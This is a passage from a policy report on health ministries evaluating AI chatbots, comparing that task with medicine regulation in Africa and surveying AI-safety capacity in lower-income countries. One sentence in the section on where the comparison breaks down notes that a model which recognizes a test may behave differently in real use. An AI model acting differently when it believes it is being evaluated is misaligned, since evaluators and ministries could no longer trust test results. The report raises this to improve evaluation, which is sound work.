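Indonesia's tactic was risky. For several years WHO's laboratories received few virus samples from the country with the most deaths, so they were less likely to notice a strain that resisted drugs or spread easily between people. No such strain spread widely, but if one had, vaccine makers would have started work late, and Indonesia would probably have suffered first.

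The framework covers only flu. The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend the bargain to other diseases. Companies that take part would give WHO access to 20 percent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. Governments left the detailed rules on sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. Even if the annex was adopted on schedule, countries would have had only about half a year to ratify the agreement by late 2026, so the flu framework is probably still the only global arrangement of this kind in force.

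### Who owns the test data for AI?

A health ministry that tests a clinic chatbot produces questions in local languages, clinicians' assessments of the answers, and reports of what went wrong, all of which are valuable to others.

A ministry often gives up control of the test questions first. Okolo (2025) points out in *A new writing series* that many widely used AI tests assume knowledge of American law, history and culture. If the ministry takes its questions from these tests, someone else has set its agenda. If its nurses write their own questions in Hausa, the copyright will usually belong to the nurses or their employer, but copyright may give short factual questions little protection. The clinicians' marks have even less. The ministry's control therefore depends mostly on contracts and on keeping the questions secret.

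It is difficult for the ministry to keep its questions secret, because every question it sends to a commercial model passes through the developer's computers. Large developers generally promise not to train on business customers' data without permission, but consumer apps often allow training unless the user opts out. A tester who pastes the questions into a personal chat account may therefore give away the whole set. Running a downloadable model on the ministry's own machines keeps the questions off the developer's computers.

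Training on the questions could make the model better at answering nurses in Hausa, but the ministry then needs other questions to test it. If the ministry has 1,000 questions, it could give developers 600 to train on, in exchange for something it wants, and keep 400 secret. If a chatbot later scores 85 percent on the released questions and 70 percent on equally hard secret ones, much of its improvement doesn't carry over to new questions. With sets this large, chance alone would almost never produce a 15-point gap.

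The ministry has less to bargain with than Indonesia had, because a developer can hire its own Hausa speakers to write questions. Reports of failures in real clinics are harder to replace, since they show what nurses actually ask and where the answers mislead them. These reports may contain patients' details, which the ministry has to remove before sharing them.

| Check | Weak local ownership | Stronger local ownership |
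|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The vendor picks an English test | Nurses and the ministry pick the tasks and languages |
| Who holds the money? | The vendor or a donor pays the testers | The ministry pays them, or manages the grant |
| Who keeps the data? | Questions and answers sit in the vendor's account | The ministry keeps the originals and decides who gets copies |
| Who signs the paper? | The vendor publishes the score | The testers and clinicians publish under their own names |
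| Who can say no? | The vendor can train on everything and block publication | The ministry can refuse training, publish bad results and stop the purchase |

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, argue that AI assessment in the Global South lags behind deployment because nobody is required or funded to do it. They found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. They argue that AI safety institutes do not fill the gap because they concentrate on frontier models rather than systems already in use. They want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants.

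One of their own audits, of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for risk, supports the argument. The system's developers reported a score of 0.94 on a measure of how well it ranked children, where 1 is perfect. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. The auditors had money, skill and access to the data, but no right to publish. They delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that had commissioned it never released it.

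Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for an auditing organization that would benefit from such a rule, and much of their evidence comes from its projects. Their argument about the lack of a mandate is convincing. Their claim that capacity follows funded demand fits the history of global health less well, since Rwanda's well-funded program still needed years to train its specialists.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also criticize a $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026 for health, education and economic programs in lower-income countries. It offers grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's models. They expect it to fund useful services, but warn that these will depend on one company's model and on tests developed by the same company. They suggest paying for open test sets that work with any model.

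Strict local control can also slow safety work. If a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in Nigeria, a ministry using the same model in Niger needs to know that week. H3Africa's timetable would be far too slow for this. If three model generations appear each year, as Tarassenko estimates, outsiders would wait nearly three generations to see the data and nearly six to publish from it. If ten ministries each required a separate permit, a developer might also be unable to compare the same failure across languages.

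Ministries could avoid most of this drawback by sharing urgent warnings under different rules from the rest of their data. A ministry could agree in advance to send any dangerous answer to the developer and to neighbouring health ministries within two days, while keeping its secret questions and full results in the country. The developer needs the exact question to fix the fault, so the ministry would have to retire that question from the secret set and pay a nurse to write another.

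## How do countries oversee medicines they cannot fully test themselves?

Health ministries already depend on one another's warnings about medicines, because few lower-income countries can test everything they import. On 21 June 2022, a shipment of children's syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals reached The Gambia, a West African country of fewer than three million people. Pharmacies around the country sold the syrups for coughs, colds and vomiting, according to *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*. Over the next five weeks, a kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital saw far more small children with kidney failure than usual, and alerted the health ministry on 26 July. By 12 August, the country had reported 37 cases and 30 deaths.

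The ministry asked CDC for help on 23 August, and a team arrived on 16 September to work with the Gambian field epidemiology program. Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues (2023) describe the investigation in *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*. The investigators read hospital records and visited families at home. The caregivers of 26 children all said the child had taken a medicinal syrup and then stopped passing urine. Only 14 could name the maker of any medicine they had given, and eight of those named the same company.

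Interviews could implicate the syrups, but proving what was in them required laboratory tests, and The Gambia had no laboratory able to test medicines for contaminants. Samples were sent to Senegal, Ghana, France and Switzerland, according to WHO Foundation's *When Children Began Dying of Kidney Failure, WHO Acted Fast*. Tests of 23 medicine samples showed that four of Maiden's products contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, industrial solvents that poison the kidneys. In earlier outbreaks, investigators had suspected manufacturers of using diethylene glycol in place of a safer, more expensive solvent.

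WHO issued a worldwide alert on 5 October, 106 days after the shipment arrived and 71 days after the specialist's warning. By 29 September, 66 of the 78 children on the ministry's list had died. The WHO Foundation, which raises money for WHO, says the result came only ten days after the ministry asked for help, which suggests that most of the delay came before the right samples reached a laboratory. On 7 September, before the results came in, the ministry told the public to stop using paracetamol syrup, and on 16 September it did the same for promethazine syrup, because doctors had noticed that the sick children had taken them.

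India's government later said that samples kept at the factory had passed its tests, but those were not the bottles that Gambian families had bought. In 2023 The Gambia began requiring an independent laboratory to test medicines from India before they were shipped. The tests were done where there were laboratories, so the Gambian regulator could refuse a shipment without owning the equipment.

### From the factory to the clinic

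No regulator tests every batch of every medicine, even in rich countries. Most of the protection comes from a series of checks by different people, and a country that cannot do all of them can rely on others for some.

A company that wants to sell a malaria tablet in a lower-income country first compiles a dossier, which describes the ingredients and their suppliers, the manufacturing process, tests of purity and shelf life, and the evidence that the tablet works. For a new medicine, that evidence comes from clinical trials. A company making a generic, a copy of an existing medicine, usually has to show that its tablet releases the same amount of drug into the blood as the original.

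The company can then apply for WHO prequalification. WHO's assessors study the dossier, its inspectors visit the factory, and it publishes a list of the products that meet its standards. UN agencies buy only prequalified vaccines, so manufacturers have a strong reason to apply. But WHO prequalifies medicines only for certain priority diseases, such as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, so the programme does not cover cough syrup.

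The national regulator does not have to repeat WHO's work. It can use reliance, which WHO defines as taking into account and giving "significant weight to assessments performed by another regulatory authority or trusted institution" (Sithole, Ngum and colleagues, 2024, *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*). The regulator still makes its own decision. For prequalified products, WHO's collaborative procedure lets the regulator see the assessment and inspection reports and register the medicine within 90 days.

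Reliance makes sense only if the tablet on sale is the one WHO assessed. The regulator therefore checks that the strength, ingredients, suppliers and factory match. A company may make one version for Europe and export another made in a different factory, and a report on the first does not cover the second. Bastani and colleagues warn that medicines for export may face looser rules than those for domestic use.

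The regulator then reviews anything the foreign assessors had no reason to consider, such as whether the label is in a language nurses can read and whether the tablets will survive months in a hot storeroom. After approval, it carries out market surveillance by buying samples from pharmacies for testing, collecting reports of side effects and ordering recalls. The Gambia had very little market surveillance in 2022, and one observant kidney specialist did much of the work. Once WHO had identified the syrups, Gambian officials and volunteers went from house to house to collect them.

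Akanmori, Iwu-Jaja and colleagues report in *From meningitis to COVID-19 vaccines* (2025) that countries with weak regulators tend to rely solely on WHO prequalification and make no decision of their own. This works fairly well for a vaccine that WHO has studied closely, but it offers no protection against an ordinary cough syrup that no trusted body has assessed.

### Grading the regulators

WHO also assesses regulators. Its Global Benchmarking Tool uses more than 250 indicators to examine tasks such as approving products, inspecting factories, testing samples and tracking side effects, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Achieves Major Milestone in Medicines Regulation Reaching WHO Maturity Level 3*. WHO then gives the regulatory system a maturity level from 1 to 4. At level 1 only some elements of a regulatory system exist, and at level 2 the system performs its essential functions in part,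 as Sathguru's *Africa’s Regulatory Transformation* explains. At level 3 the system is stable and works well, and at level 4 it is advanced and keeps improving.

Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3, in 2018. Ten have now reached it, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026): Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Mozambique did so in August 2026. The Gambia is not among the ten.

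Countries can hold the same level for different products. South Africa's level covers vaccines, while Mozambique's covers medicines and imported vaccines. South Africa's national regulator, SAHPRA (2026), announced in August that WHO had reconfirmed its level after a new assessment. By 2025, 45 regulators in WHO's African region had assessed themselves with the tool, but WHO had formally assessed only 15 (WHO Regional Office for Africa, 2025).

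A regulator that wants others to rely on its decisions has to meet a higher standard. Devex reports that a country needs at least level 3 to apply to become a WHO Listed Authority, and that WHO then evaluates how the regulator performs in practice. A small country can therefore use a public list to decide whose reports to trust, instead of judging regulators by their reputation or their country's wealth.

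### Reviewing medicines together

Countries can also share the work of reviewing a dossier. In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia set up a scheme called ZaZiBoNa because all four had long backlogs and too few assessors. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu et al., 2020) describes how it works. A company submits the same dossier to at least two member countries and pays each of them. One country writes the first review, another writes a second, and WHO checks the quality of both. Assessors from all the active countries then discuss the reports at a meeting held every three months and recommend whether to approve the product. Each country makes its own final decision.

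By October 2019, ZaZiBoNa had considered 289 products and finished with 203. Of the 203, it recommended 56 percent for approval and 20 percent for rejection, and companies withdrew the rest. The rejections show that the scheme does not simply approve whatever companies submit.

ZaZiBoNa's effect on speed is harder to judge. The median time to a recommendation was five months in 2014, nine months in each of the next three years, 18 months in 2018 and nine again in 2019. These figures don't show how long the countries took before 2013, and they leave out the time each country spent on a dossier before the joint review and the time it took to act on the recommendation afterwards. Some countries sent the group's questions to the manufacturer late, or not at all. According to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*, the overall median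 was 12 months by the end of 2021, still much shorter than some members reported for their own procedures. *Evaluation of the Performance of the South Africa Regulatory Agency* reports that South Africa's own regulator took almost five times as long to approve new active ingredients as ZaZiBoNa's 330-day target. But 95 percent of ZaZiBoNa's products were generics, which are easier to assess. Four reviewers judged the scheme a success in 2020, but two of them worked for the Zimbabwean regulator that coordinates it, so their verdict deserves some caution.

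The East African scheme has a clearer trend. Its median time for a joint assessment fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 days in 2023, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026). This too compares the scheme with its own early years, when it was still getting established. At first the assessors travelled to Copenhagen to work alongside WHO's team, but this proved unsustainable and they now meet in East Africa. The countries have also divided up the work, so each can contribute without first becoming good at everything. Tanzania leads on evaluating medicines, Uganda on inspecting factories, Rwanda on information systems and Kenya on quality management.

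Clinical trials have their own scheme, the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF), which WHO set up in 2006. A company that wants to test a vaccine in several countries can have those countries' regulators and ethics committees review its application together, normally in 60 days, or in 30 if urgent and 10 to 14 in an emergency. Joint review helped all seven countries in a malaria vaccine trial with more than 15,000 children to start within a year. Akanmori and colleagues, most of whom work for WHO, believe separate reviews could have taken several years.

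Joint review is not always faster than review by a single country. During the West African Ebola epidemic, Mali reviewed a small vaccine trial alone in two weeks, while a joint review of a larger trial by Ghana, Nigeria, Cameroon, Mali and Senegal took three months (Akanmori, Mukanga and colleagues, 2018, *The Role of The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF)*). The larger trial was presumably harder to assess. Guinea, which had one trial to approve and outside experts to help, also finished in two weeks. The countries then did little to check that the trials kept to the approved terms. Only one inspected a site before its trial began, and planned training for inspectors never took place.

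*Joint reviews and scientific advice* (Akanmori, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70 percent of the authorities decided within 25 days on a COVID-19 treatment trial that spanned 13 African countries. The trial's 26-member consortium thought this was faster than separate reviews would have been, though it was slower than the emergency timetable. AVAREF cannot make a country decide on time. *Joint review for a phase 3 multicentre vaccine candidate against tuberculosis* (Iwu-Jaja, Rodgers and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia reviewed a vaccine trial in 2024. Reviewers offered a good deal of praise, but complained that documents reached some countries late, visas were hard to get, and rigid committees at home made it difficult to use what the group had agreed.

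The African Medicines Agency is supposed to bring these schemes together. The African Union created it by treaty in 2019, but it became operational only in October 2025, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). In October 2026 it set up seven expert committees at its headquarters in Rwanda for areas such as medicine assessment, clinical trials, inspections and laboratories. allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026) reports that 34 of the African Union's 55 members have ratified the treaty so far. The agency can give scientific opinions, but each country still decides which medicines to allow. This has helped governments accept joint review, because they keep their fees and authority, but a finished review can wait months for a national regulator's decision.

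### Checking the laboratories

A laboratory with good machines can still get results wrong if staff mislabel samples or let chemicals expire. In 2009 CDC and its partners launched the program Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA) to address such problems. Laboratory managers attend three workshops over a year or more, and in between they carry out improvement projects in their own laboratories, such as reducing the number of rejected samples. Auditors score each laboratory against a WHO checklist before and after the program. Laboratories scoring below 55 percent receive no stars, and those scoring 95 percent or more receive five.

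By the end of 2013, 617 laboratories in 47 countries had joined the program. CDC reported in 2014 that the average score rose from 39 to 64 percent in the 302 laboratories that had had both audits. That is a large gain, but 64 percent earns only one star, and few of the laboratories had reached full accreditation, in which an independent body certifies that a laboratory meets an international standard. CDC was reporting on a program it had designed and had no comparison group, and the laboratories that had not yet had a second audit may have been the slower ones.

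An audit can show that a laboratory is well run but not that its results are correct, so laboratories also use external quality assessment. An organizer sends each laboratory the same samples, such as ten tubes of blood, and knows which contain HIV. Staff test the tubes without knowing the answers and send in their results. If a laboratory misses two of four positive tubes, the organizer can help it find the cause before it misses more patients. The method is cheap and quickly shows which laboratories have a problem. Its main weakness is that staff usually know which tubes are the test and may take extra care with them.

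### How reliance could work for AI

The health ministry that wants a clinic chatbot for Hausa-speaking nurses could follow much the same steps.

| Step | Malaria tablet | Clinic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The manufacturer's dossier | The developer's own test results |
| Trusted assessment | WHO prequalification, or a listed regulator's report | A published report by an AI safety institute or another government's testers |
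| Same product | Same ingredients, strength and factory | Same model version, instructions, filters and reference documents |
| Local review | Labels, storage, local patients | Hausa questions, national treatment guidelines |
| Surveillance | Samples from pharmacies, reports of side effects | Repeat tests, reports of wrong answers |
| Check on the testers | Samples with known answers | Chatbot answers that experts have already graded |

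The evaluation report has to cover the versions, languages and graders that an official would ask any vendor about. It should also give the date, the settings and how often the graders were wrong. The ministry can then see what the report leaves out. If the foreign testers asked 1,000 questions in English about adult patients, the ministry can skip those and spend its money on perhaps 200 questions in Hausa about small children.

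The ministry can easily prove that the chatbot uses the tested model if the developer has published the model's weights. Anyone can run the weights file through a standard formula that produces a short code, which changes if even one number in the file changes. If the ministry's code matches the one in the report, the model is the same. If the chatbot uses a commercial model that runs on the developer's computers, the ministry can usually request a dated version by name, but it has to trust that the developer is supplying that version.

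The ministry can at least look for signs that the model has been swapped. Suppose the report says the model answered 90 percent of a public question set correctly, and the ministry asks the chatbot 100 questions drawn at random from the same set. If nothing had changed, its score would usually fall between about 84 and 96 percent. A score of 75 would be strong evidence that something had changed, perhaps the model, or the instructions and filters the vendor had built around it. A score of 90 would be reassuring but prove little, since two different models can easily get the same score.

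Blind checks are probably the easiest part to copy. An organizer, such as a regional body or the International Network, could collect 50 chatbot answers in Hausa and have a panel of senior clinicians agree on which ones contain a dangerous dose. Each testing team would then grade all 50 without seeing the panel's verdicts. If the panel judged ten answers dangerous, a team that caught eight of them and wrongly flagged four of the 40 safe ones would have a detection rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

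Those errors matter a great deal when the team tests a real product. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5 percent of 400 answers, or 20 in all. The team will catch about 16 of them, but it will also flag about 38 of the 380 safe answers. It will report 54 dangerous answers, or 13.5 percent, and the ministry may reject a chatbot that is much safer than it looks. Epidemiologists correct for the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

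true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, the correct 5 percent. The team needs the blind check to estimate both rates used in the correction. But a check with only ten dangerous answers is too small, because a team that catches eight of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about half to more than 90 percent. An organizer would need a few hundred answers, and the same set could test LLM judges as well as people.

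HealthAI, a Geneva nonprofit that helps governments regulate AI in health care, has made an early attempt to link regulators in this way. Its Global Regulatory Network lets national authorities exchange early warnings about AI tools and compare how they oversee them. Britain's medicines regulator joined in June 2025 as the first member, and India joined later that year. The network is closer to shared market surveillance than to prequalification. A warning from a British hospital could reach an Indian regulator faster, but a ministry that wants to approve a chatbot still needs a detailed assessment to rely on. Like AVAREF, the network depends on its members' goodwill.

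### Where the comparison breaks down

A tablet stays the same for years. If the manufacturer wants to change an ingredient or move to another factory, it has to tell the regulator, which accepts small changes with little scrutiny and reviews large ones. AI developers update their models without needing a regulator's approval, and there is no agreed definition of a small update. If three generations of frontier models appear each year, as Tarassenko estimates, each lasts about four months. The East African scheme's 259-day median would span two generations, and even the 90-day route for prequalified medicines would take three-quarters of one. Reliance on AI evaluations would have to work in days or weeks, with a short repeat test whenever the version changes. AVAREF's emergency reviews suggest that regulators can work at nearly that speed when they have a deadline and someone following up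 with them, though not for every product at once.

AI also has no standard dossier. Regulators broadly agree on what a drug company has to submit, while an AI developer chooses which tests to run and publish. Most of the applications in ZaZiBoNa were for generics, which a regulator can compare with a known original, but a chatbot has no such original. A tablet treats particular conditions, whereas the model behind the clinic chatbot will answer almost any question, so no file of evidence could cover all its uses. The ministry can narrow the problem by approving a single use, such as advice to nurses on common childhood illnesses, and requiring evidence for that use alone.

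Methods for evaluating AI are also less settled than those for testing medicines. In a drug trial, doctors can usually count who recovered and who died. Two competent teams can get quite different scores from the same AI model because one wrote better instructions, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in real use. This makes reliance riskier, because an error in the reference report spreads to everyone who uses it. Errors have spread this way with medicines. In the late 1950s, thalidomide went on sale in West Germany and Britain as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better safety data, although other countries had already approved it. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects, very few of them in the United States. If ten ministries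 rely on one AI evaluation, at least one or two of them should repeat part of it.

The reference evaluator may also publish too little for others to rely on. WHO publishes its prequalification reports for regulators to use. But Britain's AI Security Institute tests models mainly for threats such as cyberattacks, and it can't publish everything it learns from a developer's unreleased model. The institute has no list of approved models, and no equivalent of WHO certifies which AI evaluators others should trust.

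Secrecy need not rule out reliance, however, since medicine dossiers also contain trade secrets. AVAREF gives its joint assessment reports to regulators and ethics committees that ask for them and sign a confidentiality agreement, and ZaZiBoNa's assessors start work only after the manufacturer consents in writing. An AI safety institute could share its reports with a health ministry on similar terms if the developer agreed. Drug companies agree because they can't legally sell a medicine in those countries without approval. In most lower-income countries, a developer can sell a chatbot without approval, so it has much less reason to agree.

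## What AI testing capacity do lower-income countries have now?

A health ministry can rely on a foreign evaluation of a chatbot only if someone in the country can read it critically and repeat part of it. By late 2026 several governments, universities and nonprofits in lower-income countries had started work on AI evaluation and safety or promised to. Most do policy research, training or diplomacy, and few test models.

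### How many countries do anything about AI safety?

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) reported in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8 percent) showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank where Segun and Adams both work. A country counted if researchers found evidence from November 2021 to November 2023 of any government framework, such as a policy, any government action, or any work by groups outside government.

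This standard was easy to meet, because a charity's project could qualify a country whose government had done nothing. Kenya was the only African country with evidence under all three headings, and part of that evidence was a government technology plan that called for a future AI strategy to cover safety. The share of countries that could test a model was therefore probably much smaller. The method could also miss unpublished work. South Africa's draft AI policy of 2024 came too late to count.

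The Index's second edition, published in July 2026, changed the method, so its results do not directly update the 26.8 percent. It covers 39 African countries up to September 2025 and separates having a policy from carrying it out. African countries scored 22 out of 100 on average, against about 35 worldwide, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Researchers found 170 cases of an African country having a policy on one of the Index's topics, but only 21 percent of these policies were legally enforceable. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that 79.5 percent of the Index's indicators in Africa have no legal framework. These figures suggest that African countries have enforceable rules on about 4 percent of the Index's indicators.

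The Index mainly rewards policies that protect human rights, so its scores reflect a government's legal authority and intentions more than its engineers' skills. A country can therefore score high without being able to test a model. Nigeria scored 45.9, slightly above Singapore's 45.2, although Singapore produces its own testing software. Brazil scored 63.3 and the United States 53.3.

### Kenya's seat and its planned institute

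President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as Kenya's special envoy on technology in March 2024. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* describes Thigo's office as a diplomatic mission for new technologies within the Office of the President and the foreign affairs department. Opoku runs an organization that rates African governments on AI and holds Kenya up as a model, so the account is favorable. Thigo represented Kenya at the launch of the International Network in November 2024, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya was the only member without a dedicated AI safety institute, according to Segun and colleagues.

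Kenya has since taken part in the Network's joint tests, so it has more practical experience than most lower-income countries. But a diplomatic office does not provide engineers or a budget for model access, and has no authority over what a health ministry buys.

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) lists a plan to "develop a national AI risk and safety institute", alongside local safety standards and safety audits. It measures progress on all three by the number of ethics and safety policies and regulations that Kenya adopts, so the government could reach its target before the institute had tested any models. Many health training programs had the same weakness when they counted graduates and papers. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* puts the cost of the strategy at Sh152 billion, or about $1.2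 billion. That sum would have to cover everything from digital infrastructure to AI training, and the institute's share is unclear.

In September 2026, Kenya was working with Australia, Britain and other countries on an AI safety declaration focused on protecting children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). The same month, it signed a declaration on responsible AI with Anthropic.

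Outside government, the ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers and publishes work on AI safety policy. Segun and colleagues cite a 2024 ILINA article by Chege on the African Union's AI strategy, and they fault the strategy for giving little weight to technical safety measures. A group like this can help officials judge evaluations run by others, but it would need different staff and equipment to run its own.

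### Two linked bodies in South Africa

The Global Center on AI Governance had a team of 13 in its second year of operation, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). It trained about 150 researchers around the world to collect evidence for the Index's second edition. It also runs short courses with three South African universities on AI ethics, human rights and economics. It planned a free online course for 200 people and admitted more than 1,000. The courses could help officials ask vendors better questions, but they are not designed to train evaluators.

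The center's two leaders have also taken university posts abroad while keeping their jobs at the center. Rachel Adams, the chief executive, became executive director of a research center at the University of Cambridge in January 2026, and Fola Adeleke, the executive director, became an assistant professor at a Canadian business school in August 2025. Joint appointments like these might also help a ministry keep its evaluators, but they put a 13-person organization at risk of eventually losing a leader to the foreign job.

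The center co-leads the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. The hub is the twelfth laboratory in AI4D (Artificial Intelligence for Development), a program that Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, jointly fund. It is the first of the twelve to focus on policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. In one of its main projects, the hub works with community organizations to record how AI harms women and girls and to identify gaps in the policies that should protect them.

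The University of Cape Town's targets for the hub are at least six publications, training for at least 20 researchers from at least seven countries, and influence on policy in at least two African countries. The university also promises unspecified technical innovations, but none of the targets requires the hub to test a model. At those minimums, the hub would train about three researchers per country. If 40 percent joined a public testing team, as in the earlier staffing estimate, each country would gain about one person, with no backup.

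Segun and colleagues want a larger body, an African AI Safety Institute that would test locally developed models and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones. Africa hosts less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers, which they see as a serious obstacle. This shortage would rule out long tests of a model's hacking ability, but a ministry could still test a model with 200 questions in Hausa.

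### A standards center in Eswatini

On 27 October 2026 the Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa, an organization that works on AI governance and implementation, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. The standards authority leads the center and AICE Africa does most of the technical work, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The center will start by modernizing the authority's operations, partly through an AI platform that handles certification and inspection, and will train auditors and regulators later. A laboratory to test AI systems against African languages, data and social conditions is still a proposal.

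The partners plan to use two international standards, one on how an organization manages its AI and the other on managing AI risks. These are useful for checking whether a company keeps records, assigns responsibility and reviews problems, but they cannot show whether its chatbot gives the right dose. Similarly, audits of medical laboratories could not replace blind samples.

The partners say that certification will depend on validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. That order is sensible, because a certificate that nobody can back up would be worse than none. Companies and officials already expect a standards authority to inspect things, which gives it an advantage over a think tank. The new AI platform would be an easy first system to test, since the authority will have full access to it and will need to know whether it works.

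| Body | Host | Already doing | Still planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's technology envoy | Office of the President and foreign affairs department | Diplomacy and joint tests with the International Network | A national AI risk and safety institute |
| Global Center on AI Governance | Independent think tank in South Africa | The Index, policy research and courses | Surveys of public attitudes to AI in more African countries |
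| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | University of Cape Town | Research on harms to women and girls | Training at least 20 researchers and shaping policy in two countries |
| Eswatini's AI standards center | National standards authority | Modernizing the authority itself | A testing laboratory, auditor training and certification |

### India, Southeast Asia and Latin America

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. The government designed it as a network in which a central office works with universities and research institutes. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year program with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion. The mission's original budget allocated about 205 million rupees, or $2.5 million, to "safe and trusted AI". That was 0.2 percent of the total, compared with 44 percent for computing. India has far more engineers than Kenya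 or Eswatini, and its own government pays for the work, so it probably has the best chance of keeping a testing team. But its original safety budget for five years was only about 3 percent of what Britain's institute receives in one year.

No Latin American country belongs to the International Network, and Singapore is the only member from Southeast Asia. Research groups in both regions cooperate through the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which fifteen organizations launched at a summit in India in February 2026. The Global Center on AI Governance lists members including ITS Rio in Brazil; Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group; and the Khazanah Research Institute in Malaysia. Other members work on Indian and African languages. The network's members plan to gather evidence of harm from AI and share methods for assessing it.

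Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that industry representatives at the network's launch said it would be hard to afford tests that reflect thousands of languages and millions of cultural settings. Several organizations promised to help with multilingual tests and tools for reporting incidents. AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit, trains officials and brings together researchers across Asia.

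A competition has produced some of the most usable test material so far. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that 320 participants on Zindi, an African data science platform, submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make language models misbehave, of which 4,216, about one in ten, remained after checking. GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, supported the project. The result shows that African testers are available and that their submissions need a lot of checking. A national team could reuse the collection instead of building its own, as long as developers have not trained on it.

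### Who pays, and for how long?

Much of this work in Africa depends on two funders, IDRC and the FCDO. They pay for the African Hub, the Index and the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which the Global Center counts as its three major projects. Both also supported the writing of Kenya's AI strategy. The European Union and Germany funded its production, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy*.

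The center has other funders, including the Gates Foundation, the South African government and the philanthropy Luminate, so losing one would not necessarily close it. But AI4D is a joint program, and a decision to end it would affect all three major projects at once. The Wits reproductive health institute ran the same risk with its three American funders. Britain also runs the AI Security Institute, whose evaluations African governments would want to rely on. A team that depends on British money may find it harder to say that the British tests missed something.

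The funders also help shape the agenda. An IDRC staff member coauthored the paper by Segun and colleagues that recommended a dedicated African safety center, and IDRC then funded the hub. Funders who understand a subject can be useful partners, but national governments had a limited part in setting this agenda.

The grants are often small and tied to projects. In 2023 the Gates Foundation started a program that gave $7.5 million to 50 projects using generative AI in lower-income countries, an average of $150,000 each. The Global Center led a group of experts who advised the projects on ethics and gender and studied whether the technology was useful and safe. A newer program, the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, has a little over five million Canadian dollars (about $3.6 million) to find out which AI tools work in lower-income countries. IDRC calls it a first phase. Grants of this size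 can pay for a good study but not for years of repeated testing.

Two other programs focus on skills. Germany's FAIR Forward, run by the development agency GIZ, has supported AI training, open language data and policy work in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda, India and Indonesia. Officials from these seven countries also meet through a policymaker network that includes GIZ and has the Global Center as its secretariat. The UN-supported Artificial Intelligence Capacity Development Network launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026. JKUAT, a Kenyan university, joined as a founding member through its AI training center.

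Both programs could give ministries more people to hire, provided they place trainees in real jobs and do not repeat Fogarty's short courses.

### Can a body test the companies that pay it?

AI developers also pay for some of this work. Google commissioned the Global Center to produce model frameworks for sharing data and testing AI, and a training toolkit for Africa's data protection authorities. The toolkit covers AI accountability, impact assessments, monitoring and settling disputes. Google also paid for places on the center's course on the economics of AI. Meta's public policy team commissioned a report on aligning AI rules across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is one of four funders of the AI Evidence Alliance.

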